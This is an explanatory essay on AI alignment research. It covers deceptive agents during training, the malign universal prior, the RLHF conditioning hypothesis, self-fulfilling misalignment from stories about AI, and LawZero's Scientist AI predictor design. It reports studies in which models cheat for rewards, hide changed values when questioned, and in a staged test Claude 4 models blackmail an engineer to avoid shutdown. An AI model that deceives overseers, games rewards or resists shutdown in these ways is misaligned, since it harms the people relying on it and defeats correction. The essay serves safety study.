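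A deceptive agent can have a simple goal, such as making paperclips, because it can work out for itself that it should behave well during training. Training that favours simple solutions may therefore find a deceptive agent before it finds one with a complicated intended goal. The deceptive agent loses most of that advantage if the intended goal is just as simple, as predicting text may be. A deceptive agent also needs to know that it is a model in training and to care about what happens later. Predicting old text gives a model only a weak reason to learn that it is in training, and no direct reason to care about what happens later.

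The argument is plausible, but it compares the lengths of descriptions that nobody has measured. Hubinger and colleagues themselves point out a gap in it, which is that a predictor needs some account of its camera as well as a goal, and that account has to cover situations unlike any in training. The simplest account may be to consider every possible source of the data, which makes the model a general inductor.

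### Agents among a predictor's hypotheses

Paul Christiano has argued that an extremely powerful predictor could be dangerous because some of its hypotheses would contain agents. His argument concerns the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior, an idealised method of prediction. It treats every computer program as a possible source of the data and gives a program of length n bits a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. To predict, it discards the programs that don't match the data so far and takes a weighted average of the others' predictions.

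Suppose people use this method to predict what a camera will record, and make important economic decisions based on the predictions. One program that fits the data simulates the physical universe and then picks out this camera, which takes many bits to locate. Another simulates a different universe, in which intelligent beings evolve and realise that they can influence anyone who uses the universal prior. They look for cameras whose predicted recordings affect important decisions, and output exactly what such a camera would record until they choose to output something else to change a decision.

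Suppose, for illustration, that the honest program took 1,000 bits and the beings' program took 990. The beings' program would then get 2¹⁰ (1,024) times the weight, and the method would make the prediction they wanted. The argument depends on whether the beings' program would be shorter. It might be, because "a camera that matters to somebody's decisions" could take fewer bits to specify than the camera's place in the universe. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the argument more fully.

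If Christiano is right, better engineering of the training process would not remove this problem, because a system that did exactly what its designers asked, by the best known standard of ideal prediction, would still be unsafe.

Critics have raised several objections to the malign universal prior argument. No program can calculate the universal prior, so *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions how beings inside a program could search for universes that use it. This is a strong objection to the literal version, but it leaves open whether those beings could influence someone who used an approximation. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes an earlier view that there was no attack at all, because if the ideal method takes seriously the possibility that its data come from a simulation, people should too. Its author later became somewhat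 less sceptical of Christiano's argument. Cohen and Hutter reject a version of the argument in their defence of imitation learning.

A neural network doesn't evaluate every possible program, so the argument is a poor guide to what present models do. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a future network that learns a very general way of searching for explanations and, as a side effect, considers simulations too. Careful prompts wouldn't help, because anything in a prompt could also happen in a simulation. Avoiding the problem would take a model with a fixed concept of its physical camera, and they expect that confirming this would require tools for examining the model's internals.

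### Assistants after reinforcement learning

The proposal is for models that predict text, but the assistants people use have had further training. Hubinger and colleagues say that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) might leave a model that is still a predictor but behaves as if it had received a certain prompt. They call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain.

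The best argument for it is a mathematical result by Korbak and colleagues. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its pretrained probabilities. If π₀(x) is the probability that the pretrained model gives to a reply x, r(x) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then the ideal result of training is

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × e^{r(x)/β}.

This has the form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Suppose a pretrained model gives a helpful reply 10% of the time and an unhelpful one 90%. Raters judge the first reply 90% likely to be helpful and the second 10% likely, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. With β = 1, the trained model gives the helpful reply 50% of the time, the same result as updating once on the raters' evidence. With β = 0.5, the result is 90%, the same as updating twice on that evidence, and with β =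 0.25 it is 99.9%, the same as updating four times.

Light reinforcement learning leaves much of the original predictor in place, and heavy training can leave very little. In theory, replies that earn equal rewards should keep their original proportions relative to each other, but trained models often produce mainly one kind of successful answer and rarely produce others that are just as good.

The reward also doesn't determine the content of the imagined prompt. "This is a very helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" could lead to the same replies throughout training. Alternatively, the model might stop being a predictor. It has learned to work out what a goal-directed person would do next, and reinforcement learning could redirect that ability from prediction to pursuing high rewards directly. Mixing ordinary prediction back into the training might prevent this.

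Since 2023, the conditioning hypothesis has become harder to rely on. Developers now train assistants heavily with reinforcement learning, including on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can check. This rewards any method that gets the right result, even one that no author in the training data would have used. The assistants also learn to speak as AIs, the kind of character Hubinger and colleagues most wanted a model not to predict. Having the assistant predict a helpful human instead would also be a problem, because it would claim to be human.

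The essay *a case for llms as self predictors* argues that these assistants can still be described as predictors, but that they now predict themselves. It claims that training on human preferences encourages a model to represent its users' thinking, including what they expect of the model, and that it is therefore unsurprising that models from different companies learn to recognise when somebody is testing them. A predictor might recognise a test because contrived requests to an AI usually are tests, but an agent with its own goals would also have reason to recognise one, so this ability doesn't show that the assistants are predictors.

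A critic commenting on Hudson's essay doubted that conditioning would be much use even if the hypothesis held. The critic argued that its advantage over ordinary training depends on knowing which world a prompt implies, which is difficult. Users who just try prompts until the results look good are selecting for results that look good, as reinforcement learning does. The critic also expected a model to perform worse if it had to avoid recognising that it was an AI, or if it recognised this and began to imitate older, weaker systems. Developers would then have to wait for a larger and more dangerous model to get from conditioning what reinforcement learning could already get from a smaller one.

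Hudson's essay reports that even the paper's authors had mostly moved on to other work by 2024. Hudson largely accepted the criticism for the models of that time, but replied that companies would build the larger models anyway and somebody should prepare for the problems. Another commenter still considered a predictor that predicts a deceptive AI to be a huge and important problem. That danger exists whether or not anyone adopts the proposal, because ordinary users also ask models for unusually good work.

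Hubinger and colleagues suggested ways to test the conditioning hypothesis. Researchers could check whether each thing a trained assistant does can be reproduced by prompting the pretrained model. They could also ask both models whether they want money or would resist being shut down, and compare the answers with people's. An assistant that seemed much more driven than people would probably not be predicting an ordinary human, but it could still be predicting a very driven AI. A deceptive agent could also give whatever answers made it look harmless. The careful prompts described above offer protection only if the assistant is still a predictor, which its answers alone can't establish.

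## Text about AI that shapes the models trained on it

An assistant that predicts how an AI would answer has to rely on text about AI, much of which is fiction or warnings. A model may learn from this text that AI characters deceive people and resist being switched off. If a company then tells the model that it is an AI, the model may write what such a character would do. If the company also lets it send emails or run programs, it may do those things as well as write about them. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment because the model would be acting against its developers' intentions, and warnings about such behaviour would have helped to cause it.

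Suppose that in stories about a character who is about to be replaced, humans sabotage the replacement 2% of the time and AIs 40% of the time. The predictor with the lowest loss forecasts sabotage at those same rates, so starting the text with "You are an AI" raises its forecast from 2% to 40%. The stories were already written, so the model's forecasts could not affect them. The influence term is therefore zero, and training never rewarded the model for making AIs behave badly.

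### Training models on different accounts of AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (ICML 2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by training models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents.

One version used ordinary text. For another, the researchers used a keyword list to remove nearly everything about AI. The list caught any document that mentioned Skynet or large language models, for example, and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". This removed about 9% of the text, which they replaced with repeats of other documents. Two more versions used the ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries, in which an AI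 faces a high-stakes choice and chooses well in one version and badly in the other.

To measure misalignment, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on publications about AI safety, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, the model being tested is designing its successor and can either make it adopt the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. No documents covered the other 1,503, which tested whether the effect spread to new situations.

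The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The last column gives the rates after assistant training, when the prompt described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

| Text about AI | Covered questions | New questions | Covered questions, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
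| Bad examples added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Bad examples added in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% |
| Bad examples added in a short final stage | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Good examples added in midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 13.8% |
| Good examples added in a short final stage | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

The clearest result is that the good examples lowered the rate, including on questions that none of the documents covered. Bad examples had a large effect only when the researchers added them late.

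The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misbehave is weaker. Removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 points on the covered questions, but the keyword list removed neutral and favourable text as well as frightening text. A model that answered at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model may have scored 44.7% partly because it was small and often couldn't tell the options apart. Its answers also depended more on the order of the options than the other versions' answers did.

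### What survived later training

The assistant training used about 2.15 million example conversations, then pairs of better and worse replies. It narrowed the gap between the ordinary model and the one with good examples throughout to 24 points. Tice and colleagues then trained the models further on multiple-choice questions and Python programs, and the rates stayed roughly the same.

One result contradicts the simple version of the hypothesis. The model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining ended up with a lower rate than the ordinary model, 20.9% against 33.5%. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was given many examples of it. But the models given bad examples late ended up worse than the ordinary one, and nobody has explained why the timing matters so much.

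OLMo 2, an open model of similar size trained without any of these documents, scored 7.7% on the same questions after its own assistant training. This suggests that ordinary methods can do as well on this test without good examples, though the comparison is rough because OLMo 2's training also differed in many other respects.

The good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer starts to behave badly in general. All the main versions became misaligned in this way after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips. The researchers also tried old novels rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as one that gives Huckleberry Finn a loyal machine companion, but these had much less effect than the invented documents. The invented documents may have worked partly because they were so similar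 to the test.

Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the researchers trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much the rates vary by chance. The good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four points.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Other experiments support the basic effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes one in which training a model on documents stating that language models often cheat to get rewards made it cheat more, and training it on documents stating the opposite made it cheat less.

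The most direct replication gave a mixed result. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of the good examples from *Alignment Pretraining*, another on the same amount of the bad examples, and the third on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and programming problems, with no safety training.

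On the original questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though closer together. In conversation tests, the model with good examples and the model with bad examples mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the model with neither. The model with bad examples did better than the one with good examples on a test of concern for human well-being. On tasks where the models could cheat on a programming problem or secretly break rules, the three did not differ significantly on average.

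This is strong evidence that a low rate on multiple-choice questions can be a poor predictor of how a model will act. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document about alignment may draw a model's attention to the subject, which could explain why both kinds helped in conversation. But the experiment added the documents only after pretraining, so it doesn't show what effect they would have had if they had been included from the start.

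Anthropic's researchers are more confident that stories about AI affect the models trained on them. In a staged test, Claude 4 models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the models fell back on what they had learned about AI characters in pretraining, most likely from science fiction, because their safety training had covered ordinary conversations but not tasks that involve using tools. They behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had improved only the character called Claude.

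They then trained models on stories about AIs that behave well. Misbehaviour fell, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. A larger collection, which also included documents about the written principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Unlike OpenAI's, that training was meant to make the model harmless, so it may have reinforced what the model had learned from the documents.

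Anthropic made a stronger claim in public. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* quotes the company's belief that the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". The experiments don't establish this, because the researchers added good stories without removing any bad ones, and good stories could reduce blackmail whatever had caused it.

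### How easily other training overrides a description

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when later training conflicts with such documents. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, and trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules. They then gave the model 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

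The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the clerk broke the charter by choosing a cheaper crew. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

Descriptions also gave uneven results for rules that the examples never demonstrated. The documents covered seven rules, but the example decisions in this test used only five. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The increase was smaller when the documents described these two rules without showing any clerk applying them.

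Text meant to shape a model's values may work better if it appears earlier in training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short comments to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. In each comment, an imagined assistant judged the text in the first person by a set of principles. Models with 3 billion parameters followed the principles more closely, and made safer choices in unfamiliar dilemmas, if the comments appeared from the beginning rather than only in midtraining. Comments in midtraining alone were enough to help the models resist users who tried to trick them into giving harmful answers.

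*Alignment Pretraining* found a large effect from late examples, which seems to conflict with this result, but that effect was largest before assistant training, and Minder and colleagues tested finished assistants. They also showed the model how the assistant itself should speak, while the documents in *Alignment Pretraining* mostly described what AIs do. The advantage depended on later conversations using the same voice.

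### The wrong thing to predict

Together, the experiments show that descriptions of AI can change how a model answers when it is cast as an AI, mainly in situations like those described. They don't show that the model has the goal of making the descriptions come true. Ordinary fitting explains the good and bad examples equally well, since in each case the model learned to continue text about AI the way its training documents did. To show such a goal, an experiment would have to find a model taking steps to make other AIs behave as predicted, and none of these experiments tested for that.

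The developers misspecified the prediction target. They want to know what a trustworthy assistant would do, but a pretrained model estimates how text about an AI would continue. The hospital in the radiotherapy example made a similar mistake when it asked who would survive instead of who would benefit from treatment. A better predictor would reproduce the AI characters in its training text more faithfully, including their faults.

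Developers can change the text, but they have to decide what good behaviour is and describe it for situations they haven't foreseen. Russell's doubts about writing down objectives apply here too, though less severely, because a model can generalise from examples. The two rules missing from the clerks' example decisions suggest that current models do this unreliably.

### When models' output becomes training text

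In the examples so far, people chose the training documents, even when models wrote them. A model's output, or news about its behaviour, can also reach the internet and become training text for later models. The coverage of Claude's blackmail is an example. *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) reported the explanation to a general audience, and the report itself connects AI with blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so those models couldn't have learned about the test during pretraining.

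Such a loop could make behaviour worse even if no model gained from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each model learns about AI only from stories about the previous model, and misbehaves half as often as the AIs in those stories. Suppose journalists are also four times as likely to report an incident of misbehaviour as one of good behaviour. If 20% of the first stories show misbehaviour, the first model misbehaves 10% of the time, and 31% of the next stories show misbehaviour. That share keeps rising towards 67%, where models misbehave a third of the time. If journalists were only one and a half times as likely to report misbehaviour, the misbehaviour would die out.

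In this example the stories become harder to predict. An ideal predictor's average loss is 0.50 nats per story when the chance of misbehaviour is 20%, and 0.64 nats when it is 67%. A loop through training data therefore doesn't automatically make text easier to predict, whereas it would if models were steering the text to reduce their loss.

For the loop to favour models that make future text easier to predict, four things would have to hold:

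- Models would have to write enough of the later text to affect its average difficulty, and some would have to make it easier than others.
- The benefit would have to go mainly to the successors of the model that caused it.
- Developers, or the market, would have to select models partly on that benefit.
- The successors would have to inherit the tendency to write predictable text.

The public internet makes the second condition hard to meet. Suppose that the average loss is 2 nats per token on human text, 1 on the repetitive output of company A's model, and 1.8 on the more varied output of company B's model. If both companies train on the same web text, of which 90% is human and 5% comes from each model, both have a loss of 1.94, and A's repetitive style lowers B's loss as much as A's. But if each company trains on 90% human text and 10% text from its own model, A's loss is 1.90 and B's is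 1.98.

Even then, A gains an advantage only if somebody compares the two losses and builds on the model with the lower loss. Developers usually compare models on the same test text, where A's easier training data would give it no advantage. Customers choose models for their usefulness and may dislike repetitive writing. Selection between generations is also slow. A company releases a few major models a year, whereas the population-based training that favoured easier data in small experiments could copy the best learners every few steps. Selection could be stronger inside a company that trained many candidate models, each on conversations with its own users, and kept whichever predicted its own conversations best.

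A model could in principle inherit traits from earlier models through their output. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports research in which models acquired traits from other models' output, including a liking for owls and violent tendencies, even though the training data never referred to violence. It is less clear that such traits would pass between generations of models that differ in design and starting parameters. A new model could also inherit a habit by imitating text that displays it.

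No published experiment seems to have found that selection between model generations favours models that make later text more predictable. There is good evidence that models trained repeatedly on model output lose variety, which is easily confused with such selection. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained language models on their predecessors' text and found that rare content disappeared first. The loss was much smaller when they kept some of the original human text in the training data.

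Chance alone can produce this loss of variety. Suppose an expression appears in 1% of the texts a model generates, and the next model is trained only on 100 of those texts. The expression has a 37% chance of appearing in none of them. If it doesn't appear and the new model estimates probabilities simply by counting, that model will never use the expression, and neither will any model trained only on its output. The text becomes easier to predict even though nobody selected a model for that effect.

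An experiment could separate the two effects by running many lines of models, each trained partly on its own earlier output. In one group, the researchers would regularly replace the lines that had the highest loss on their own data with copies of those that had the lowest. In the other, they would choose the lines to copy at random. Both groups would probably lose variety, but if the first consistently lost it faster, only selection would explain the difference.

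## Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no stake in outcomes

A model trained on ordinary text learns what people say about the world, but also picks up the aims that led them to say it. Scientist AI is a proposal for learning from the same text without picking up those aims. It comes from LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes the design and argues mathematically that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. "Disinterested" here means that the predictor has no stake in what its predictions bring about.

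An earlier paper from Bengio's team, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), introduced Scientist AI. It treats agency as a combination of intelligence, means of acting and goals, and argues that most loss-of-control dangers require all three. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, act only by reporting probabilities, and have no goals. Where an answer might influence events, the 2025 paper suggested asking the AI what would happen if its answer had no effect, as with a counterfactual oracle. The 2026 design has the predictor take people's reactions into account. A forecast can then be right even after people hear it, but several different forecasts may each be right if announced.

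### Rewriting text as records of who said what

Before training, a program would rewrite every source as statements that are either true or false. A measurement, a proved theorem or the output of a program can enter as fact. Nearly everything else enters as a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company's claim that its product is safe. The data would record that the company said so and when, but leave open whether the product is safe.

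Suppose a robot in a novel says, "I will do anything to stop them switching me off." Ordinary pretraining rewards a model for producing that sentence, in the first person, wherever it fits. The rewritten record would be "In a novel from 2019, a robot says, 'I will do anything to stop them switching me off.'" The predictor would have to explain why an author gave a robot a line expressing a wish to survive, and it would not be trained to speak as the robot.

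The rewriting also separates what people will say from what is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of products like the company's are safe, and that companies call their products safe 99% of the time when they are and 90% of the time when they aren't. The chance that the company calls its product safe is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.90, or 97.2%. If it does, the chance that the product is safe is 0.792/0.972, or 81.5%. A model uses the first probability to complete the company's press release, but customers need to know the second.

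There may be no record that states whether the product is safe, so the predictor has to learn about it indirectly. A second model, the Explainer, suggests possible explanations for each record. When the record contains somebody's claim, one of those explanations must be that the claim is true. If the product is unsafe, for example, that would help explain later accident reports and lawsuits as well as the wording of the press release. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to favor such factual explanations because a single fact can account for what many people say. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat, and expect the predictor to learn more about the people making the claims without coming to treat the claims as true. This is still an assumption, since a widespread misconception can also explain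 what many people say.

### One right answer to each question

The training target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that remains after combining prior expectations with the evidence:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n).

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, and D_n is a fixed collection of n records. P_0 is the prior, which gives more weight to theories with shorter descriptions. The training objective is zero only if the predictor gives exactly this probability for every question in a very large family.

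The posterior averages over theories instead of choosing one. Suppose two theories fit the records equally well, and one gives a chemical a 40% chance of causing harm while the other gives it none. The posterior probability of harm is 20%. Ordinary training could settle on either theory, and if it settled on the second, the model would put the chance of harm at zero.

If a question has only one right answer, a hidden aim can't affect which right answer the system gives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out an exception for questions with an impossible premise. A conditional probability is a fraction whose denominator is the probability of the condition, so when the condition is impossible, the fraction is zero divided by zero and any answer satisfies the objective. The system would have to detect such questions and refuse to answer them.

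Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the kind of model. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor. It will also only approximate the posterior, because an exact calculation would take far too much computation.

### Training that ignores consequences

Under consequence-invariant training, developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers cause after release, or because of what anyone expects or wants them to cause. This rules out reinforcement learning from users' approval. It also restricts how engineers choose among checkpoints, the versions of a model they usually save during training so they can keep the best. They may not keep the checkpoint with the lowest error after release, because that could favour one whose clients tended to do what it predicted. They may compare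 checkpoints only on the fixed records.

Developers could still add later events to their records and train a new predictor on the larger collection. That predictor would learn what followed the old one's forecasts in the same way it would learn about anything else. But the developers must not choose which predictors to build next based on the results of using earlier ones. That would be hard for a company whose customers judge it by those results.

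The formal definition compares futures that the prior treats as interchangeable. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The chance of going up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so a predictor judged only on accuracy could steer the number in either direction through its choice of forecast.

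But nothing in the past distinguishes up from down, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat them alike. If it forecasts a 70% chance of going up from −5, it must forecast a 70% chance of going down from +5. It can't push the number towards +10 from every starting point, because that would mean pushing it up from both −5 and +5. It could still push the number towards zero from both sides, since swapping up and down leaves that pattern unchanged. The protection covers only outcomes with a suitable mirror image, and the paper doesn't work out how many real harms have one.

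A half-trained predictor will fail this test because of its random errors, so the requirement is that training never favour a predictor over its mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to check from outside, and that it is still unclear how exactly it relates to the plain rule about rewards and checkpoints.

### Forecasting the effects of its own answers

A predictor trained this way can still forecast what its answers would do. The outer code puts the answer to it as a supposition, such as "If the newspaper published a 60% chance of a bank run, how likely would a run be?" In symbols, the predictor estimates

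Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q)),

where Q is the predictor, Q̃ is the answer released, and "do" means that somebody sets that answer to q from outside. The predictor can work this out from records of how depositors behave, as it would for a forecast by anyone else. Training compares its estimate with the posterior, and no information about what later happens to the bank flows back into that training run.

The "do" is needed because an answer can also be evidence. Someone who hears that a well-informed system gave a 90% chance of a run might infer that the bank was already in trouble. When the answer is set from outside, it can change the forecast of what depositors will do next, but not the estimate of what is already in the bank's accounts.

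Learning to answer such questions well is hard because each event has a recorded outcome only for the forecast that somebody published. Heitzig (2026) lists this as an open question in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, and Fornasiere and colleagues also call accurate evaluation an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts change outcomes and adding the results to the data.

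### The code that decides what to release

The predictor only returns probabilities. Separate code, which people can read and audit, decides what to release and may also make plans or use tools. In an example from Lu and Bengio, this code proposes installing a patch for a software flaw. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create another weakness, and the code compares these estimates with preset limits.

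The code applies a similar check, called a guardrail, to the predictor's own answers. If p is the probability of harm, the odds are p/(1 − p), and logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds. The guardrail calculates

logit Q(harm | answer released) − logit Q(harm | answer withheld)

and withholds the answer if the difference reaches a threshold, α. An answer that raised the chance of harm from 1% to 2% would give a difference of 0.70, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it.

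The same threshold would let through an answer that raised the chance of harm from 50% to 60%, because the log-odds would rise by only 0.41. Small effects can also add up. If 500 answers each added 0.009 to the log-odds and the effects accumulated, a threshold of 0.01 would pass every answer, yet together they would raise a 1% chance of harm to about 48%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, A_safe, for the whole period of use. Somebody has to check, or assume, that even an ideal predictor behind this guardrail would stay within that limit. The rule also treats silence as safe, which would be wrong for a system that people rely on for flood warnings.

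### The safety bound

No real predictor will match the posterior exactly, so the safety argument is about imperfect predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a threshold, A_safe, compared with never answering.

The network starts training with random internal numbers. Imagine sorting all the predictors that could result from this randomness into narrow bands by their training loss. R_shell is the share of dangerous predictors in the worst band. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within any band. At every step of training,

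probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at most one in a billion random predictors in any band is dangerous, and that training makes dangerous predictors at most a thousand times as common. The chance of ending up with one is then at most 10⁻⁹ × 10³ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. If training could make them a billion times as common, the bound would be 1, so it would offer no protection.

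The overall probability is an average of the dangerous shares in the different bands, weighted by how often training produces predictors in each band. None of those shares exceeds C_bad × R_shell, so the overall probability doesn't either. The hard part is showing that this product is small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 initially healthy users, the predictor might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

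A real network's errors aren't independent, because the same internal numbers produce all of them. A single systematic error, such as underestimating harm whenever a user sounds grateful, might let all 10,000 replies through. If 1% of the predictors in a band made that error, at least 1% of the band would be dangerous. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could stop being rare if predictors can vary widely in dangerous ways with little change in their loss.

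They argue that C_bad is small because consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. It could favour them only by accident, if danger happened to correlate with something that training does respond to.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if a finite C_bad exists |
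| With enough training, the predictor is rarely confident where the posterior isn't | Proved, if the predictor approaches the posterior |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | Argued |
| Training doesn't make them much more common | Argued |
| Statements of fact inside the predictor mean what people take them to mean | Assumed, with supporting arguments |
| An ideal predictor behind the guardrail would be safe enough | Assumed |

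A simpler result doesn't depend on the argument about C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the guarded system becomes as safe as an ideal predictor behind the same guardrail. But this doesn't guarantee the safety of predictors released before training brings them close to the posterior, and even the posterior could miss a hazard that the data don't reveal.

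### Goals that training never rewarded

An ordinary language model could match all of its training text and still pursue an aim of its own on anything written later. The Scientist AI target is stricter because it also covers questions about the future, so a perfectly trained predictor would have no room to act on a hidden aim. Nobody has a list of correct answers to those questions, so training would have to detect errors by comparing the predictor's answers with one another and with the records. Bengio and colleagues require a minimum share of the training questions to be about harm, and argue that a hidden aim could do damage only through a coordinated pattern of errors on such questions. The bound applies to that pattern regardless of its cause.

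Some outside critics doubted the earlier design. A commenter discussing *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* on LessWrong argued that a powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself. The commenter also thought that something equivalent to a persistent goal could arise wherever the system's model of the world didn't fit reality, even if all its predictions were accurate. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts the same kind of alignment failures as in AI agents, and questions whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design no longer depends on the predictor being unable to model itself, since it explicitly represents its own released answers. The commenter's point about accurate predictions is harder to answer, because accuracy gives no basis for choosing between forecasts that would all come true.

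Agents could also enter through the theories that explain the data, as in Paul Christiano's argument about the universal prior. Bengio and colleagues reply in the 2025 paper that a goal makes a theory longer and so reduces its weight. That addresses a goal added to an otherwise honest theory, but Christiano's concern was that the agents' theory might be the shorter one. Bengio and colleagues add that a posterior containing a malicious agent would also predict the agent's harms, which would make the guardrail more cautious. This applies when the theory describes the agent's harmful acts, but Christiano's agents would choose what their theory predicts, including its predictions about harm.

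### Knowledge that the predictor can't put into words

A network might contain information that never reaches its answers, such as the off-screen tampering in the camera example. The Explainer is a partial remedy. It has to state in words which facts a prediction relies on. The predictor assigns each fact a probability, and training penalises probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. Bengio and colleagues accept that information that can't be put into words could remain hidden. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes a system that may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

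The formal guarantee is not enough for a guardrail because it covers only confident predictions. A prediction of 50% never violates it, even if information inside the network could have settled the question. Suppose the predictor gives harm a 50% chance whether or not the code releases an answer. The guardrail would find no difference in risk and release the answer. To prevent this, the designers would also have to make the code withhold answers whenever the predictor is very unsure, as Bengio and colleagues recommend for dangerous situations.

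### A rewriting program that nobody has finished

The 2026 paper specifies what the rewriting must achieve but gives no complete method. The rewriting program would have to sort an enormous amount of text into facts and claims, and any falsehood it marked as fact would be treated as certain during training. The design treats most sources as claims and calls for checks on suspicious records, but it doesn't rule out an attack on the program.

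Even perfect rewriting wouldn't remove the predictor's ability to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could in principle reproduce an ordinary language model's next-word probabilities, because the records still contain everything people wrote. The 2025 paper warns that a user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to reach some goal and then act on the answers. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest letting the public ask only about facts, not about how agents behave. That would rule out many forecasts people want, such as whether a president will sign a treaty.

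### Whether anyone can measure the two terms

Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell in practice, so Bengio and colleagues propose training predictors from many random starts and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would be only weak evidence for it. If researchers examined 1,000 randomly chosen predictors in a band and none was dangerous, they could be 95% confident only that the dangerous share was below about 0.3%. With a thousandfold enrichment, the bound would be about 3, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Random networks also almost never have a low loss, so it would be hard to find even 1,000 in the bands that matter most.

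LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the argument formally, under assumptions that still need experimental tests. For example, researchers could ask the predictor about the same claim in different wordings and languages and check whether its probabilities agree. They could also retrain an existing language model on rewritten data and compare its safety and accuracy with the original's. LawZero doesn't seem to have published results from such tests, or any estimate of the two terms.

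The evidence for the training method comes from much smaller problems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* reports that researchers had used similar methods only for short theories in particular fields, with networks far smaller than leading AI models. According to a summary of Robert Wiblin's 2026 interview with Bengio, LawZero has raised about $35 million, and training a full-scale version from scratch would be expensive.

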